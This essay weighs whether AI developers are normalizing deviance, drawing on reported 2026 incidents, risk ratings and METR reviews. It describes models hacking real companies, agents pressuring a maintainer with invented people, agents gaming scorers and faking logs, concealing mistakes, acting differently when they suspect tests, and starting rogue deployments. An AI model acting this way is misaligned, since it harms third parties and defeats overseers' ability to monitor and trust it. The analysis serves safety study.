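Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins was reassuring. The evaluation partner that built the tests had mistakenly left the internet connected, while the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It also wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic later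 retreated from that letter.

The misconfiguration was necessary for these incidents, but it can't explain why models behaved differently under the same conditions. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarize three of the cases. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but took its ability to reach the target as permission to attack. An unreleased model stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%.

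Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as evidence that the model had made an honest mistake. Within six weeks, by September, Anthropic had reached the less comforting conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief because the belief let the model continue. Anthropic's first response supports the prediction about reassurance, but its September assessment counts against it.

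AISI's tests included a clearer example of a near miss. An agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In another incident, a member of the public avoided harm by running suspicious code in isolation. Although nobody came to harm, AISI published a report within days and no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default.

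Anthropic also cites a clean record in its formal case that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That claim is reasonable if the new models resemble the old ones, but a handful of earlier models is a short record, and Anthropic knows only that it found no such misalignment in them.

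### Anthropic's rating and METR's review

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that misaligned models contribute to a catastrophe, beginning with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic used almost the same words the following February, then raised the rating slightly in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In August it raised the rating again, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

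| Date | Models | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Those Anthropic had by 15 July | "low" |

Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" is good evidence against the prediction that ratings stay flat. OpenAI also raised its rating of one model's hacking ability to "Critical". However, Anthropic did not give probabilities for its ratings, so the change could mean the risk doubled or rose twentyfold. Its reports also define the threat slightly differently. And since each report covers more capable models than the last, Anthropic might have raised the rating even without any incidents.

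In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published an outside review of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk in July was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

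These conclusions are consistent because a model can be safe either by not trying to cause a catastrophe or by being unable to. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason stops applying as models improve. Anthropic had acknowledged a similar problem in April, when it wrote that its methods would not be rigorous enough for more capable models.

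METR had raised related objections earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk in July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

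By this report's test for underrating, it is unclear whether the August rating is too low. Nobody has shown that it is below the lowest estimate a competent analyst could defend, and METR's best guess matches it. But METR has doubts about the methods, so Anthropic has not shown that the rating is right either.

### Do outsiders rate the threat higher?

METR's agreement with Anthropic is evidence against the prediction that outsiders will be more worried than developers, but its strength depends on how free METR was to disagree. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future.

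Readers can check less of METR's November report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help competitors. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

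METR has been open about its own incentives. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR needs good relations with these companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. This makes METR more likely to agree with them, although it still criticized Anthropic's evidence harshly.

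METR's assessment for that report was more worrying than "very low" might suggest. METR examined whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months. These findings do not directly contradict Anthropic's ratings, which concerned catastrophe, because a small rogue deployment might do little damage.

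Outsiders also disagree strongly with one another. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, treat the recent incidents primarily as a security problem. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They think more capable agents will need better controls, so they do not consider the problem solved. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

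Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack, is far more alarmed. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on ways to undermine their scoring. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Cotra personally thinks the July incident was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover, which could begin inside an AI company. Cotra expects agents to be able to sustain a hidden rogue deployment within about six months.

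Much of the disagreement is about whether future warnings will be as visible as recent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan think recent events support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' misbehaviour became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Cotra fears that the next warning may be harder to see, because agents could hide better and companies could play down what they find.

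The July attack is only limited evidence that agents are bad at hiding their actions, because they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive human investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents tested a way to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. The tests were small and fairly obvious, but a successful version would have been harder to find. On the other hand, Cotra's extrapolation starts from one unusually severe incident, and the interval between it and earlier ones is too short to establish a trend.

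### Has AI development normalized deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that the four conditions that preceded earlier disasters are all present in AI development:

- *Production pressure* comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, so people who want to delay a release have to prove their case.
- *False assurance from prior success* arises when a company treats good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence that its next model is safe.
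- *Structural secrecy* separates safety researchers from the people who decide on releases.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs because companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the official certification work on the 737 MAX.

Barkett and colleagues make a strong case for production pressure but a weaker one for eroding oversight. AI companies had little oversight to erode, and METR's access improved during 2026. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR more non-public information and more editorial freedom than it had in its earlier evaluations. Oversight may still be far too weak, but it is improving, whereas Barkett and colleagues describe a decline at the aviation regulator.

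Conditions also predict little if they are common, and most companies face competition, divide work between departments and trust products that have worked before. Barkett and colleagues accept that the evidence fits both normalization and an industry that is learning under difficult conditions, and write that "consistency is not proof". They also note that AI companies are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

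Lemieux and Abouzeid, Georgetown University researchers who apply criminology to AI incidents, find that structural secrecy and missed warnings fit the record, but they call normalization "a hypothesis". They argue that one episode per organization can't show repeated acceptance, and that the public record contains no decision history long enough to test the hypothesis. Vaughan, by contrast, had years of NASA's launch reviews.

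OpenAI's several decisions not to stop during its single episode would show normalization only if the people who made the later decisions relied on the earlier ones. If OpenAI is right that its leaders did not know how significant the agents' messages were, the episode is better evidence of structural secrecy.

Reward hacking is a stronger candidate, because OpenAI patches it case by case, much as NASA came to treat foam damage as routine maintenance. The comparison would be convincing if documents showed that OpenAI once considered some kind of cheating a reason to stop training, then later accepted it because nothing bad had happened. No such documents are public. OpenAI may instead have expected reward hacking from the start and judged each case on its merits.

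#### Changes to the rules

Published safety policies are a more direct test of whether limits loosen. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company will add safeguards or hold back a model. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized its third version for dropping commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. The August *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

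Normalization predicts changes such as dropping a commitment to stop. But a company could also drop one because it found the commitment unworkable, and a new threshold may be stricter, looser or merely clearer. Some changes also go in the other direction, such as the pause rule that OpenAI adopted after the July attack.

Barkett and colleagues propose to tell learning from normalization by collecting every revision of the companies' policies and checking whether changes follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Under normalization, the language should become more permissive over time. The test is sensible but has two weaknesses. If a company has revised its policy eight times, at least seven of the revisions would have to make it more permissive before chance became an unlikely explanation, since eight coin tosses give seven or more heads about 3.5% of the time. And leading companies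 now release models so often that almost any revision will come shortly after a competitor's release. Internal records of why a company made each change would be more informative than the dates.

### Warnings that stalled, and warnings that staff overruled

The May sighting at OpenAI is the clearest example of a warning that stalled between teams. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had a similar problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that its security system linked the first signs into a coherent alert but did not rate the alert as serious enough to call out the staff on duty.

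Many other late discoveries involved signals that nobody had seen. OpenAI took six weeks to find that models had been writing themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. Anthropic's search missed the January break-in, and for eleven months its filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats with its models. A company can fix such failures with better monitoring. Vaughan's theory concerns information that someone in the organization already has, so these cases do little to support it.

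In an earlier case at OpenAI, the warning reached the people in charge. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, began to withdraw it three days later and concluded that the release had been the wrong call.

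That decision resembles NASA's demand for quantitative data before it would cancel a launch, and structural secrecy does not explain it. OpenAI had numbers in favour of release and only an impression against it, because none of the tests it used to decide on releases was specifically for flattery. The testers' unease was a reason to look for the missing test, even though it was weak evidence. A company that delayed every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

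#### The October dismissals

Warnings also depend on whether staff feel able to give them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

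The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and a researcher who works with outside evaluators could break a reasonable rule. A company could also use a vague rule to punish people who tell evaluators unwelcome things.

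The dismissals' effect on other staff depends less on which side is right than on whether staff know the policy's limits. Even if OpenAI enforced a fair policy, employees who don't know its limits may tell evaluators less, or also keep quiet internally. If OpenAI explained the limits clearly, the dismissals might have little effect. No published figures show whether staff raised fewer concerns afterwards, and a drop could also mean there were fewer problems to report.

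### Disclosures, pauses and calls to slow down

In several ways, AI developers have behaved unlike organizations that have stopped noticing danger. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents, some of which outsiders might never have found. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, credits the company in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself. Anthropic also restarted a training run after finding that a bug had trained an early version of a model on misbehaviour. OpenAI paused evaluations and some training over the summer.

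OpenAI and Anthropic's Amodei have both called for slower progress. OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the industry could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In reply to Calvin's criticism, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and support for a California law on AI safety.

These actions are strong evidence that developers see a threat, but weaker evidence that they have escaped production pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. A company that wants everyone to slow down but won't do so alone is under the competitive pressure that the theory describes. Its leaders may rate the threat correctly and still accept a risk that they would avoid if their rivals did too.

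Developers can also benefit from appearing candid. Barkett and colleagues observe that talking about safety is part of some companies' commercial identity. Pauses and restarted training runs are more convincing than statements because the developer loses time. Disclosures fall in between because OpenAI's framework, according to an analyst who spoke to ABC News, remains internal and voluntary. The company still chooses which cases to publish.

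| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Harmless incidents reassure staff | Mixed: early explanations were reassuring, but Anthropic revised its view and AISI changed its tests |
| Limits loosen | Mixed: Anthropic dropped some commitments to stop, while OpenAI added rules for pausing |
| Warnings stall between teams | Supported by one well-documented case at OpenAI |
| Ratings stay flat | Contradicted at Anthropic, although its ratings are vague |
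| Outsiders rate the threat higher | Mostly unsupported: METR agreed on the level, and other outsiders disagree with one another |

### Where the comparison with older industries fails

NASA flew much the same booster joint on every shuttle mission before Challenger, so damage on one flight was evidence about the next. AI developers replace their models every few months. An incident with one model may be weak evidence about its successor, which could be better trained, more capable or both. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. A company that pools incidents across models gets a larger sample, but the sample may describe models it no longer uses.

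After a near miss, AI developers can put the model back into nearly the same situation many times and change one detail at a time. This is an advantage over NASA, which could not refly a damaged shuttle a hundred times to see how often the seals held. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Experiments like this can show why a near miss happened and produce a large sample within days.

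But the results are reliable only if models behave the same way during a test as they do elsewhere, and a model may recognize that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks a situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 30% of evaluation runs, the measured rate will be

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%

If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate will be

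0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

The developer would see misbehaviour fall by more than half, although the new model would be just as dangerous in situations it thought were real. Anthropic and AISI disagree over a real case of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they differ on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

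Developers can look for signs of such suspicion by reading a model's reasoning, but training can make the reasoning less informative. In experiments published in 2025, models that were penalized for writing down an intention to cheat learned to hide it and kept cheating. Lemieux and Abouzeid also report that Anthropic found it had exposed models' reasoning to grading in several training runs, which "substantially damaged" its ability to monitor one line of models. The closest parallel at NASA is the leak test that damaged the putty, but NASA's engineers could still inspect the seals afterwards.
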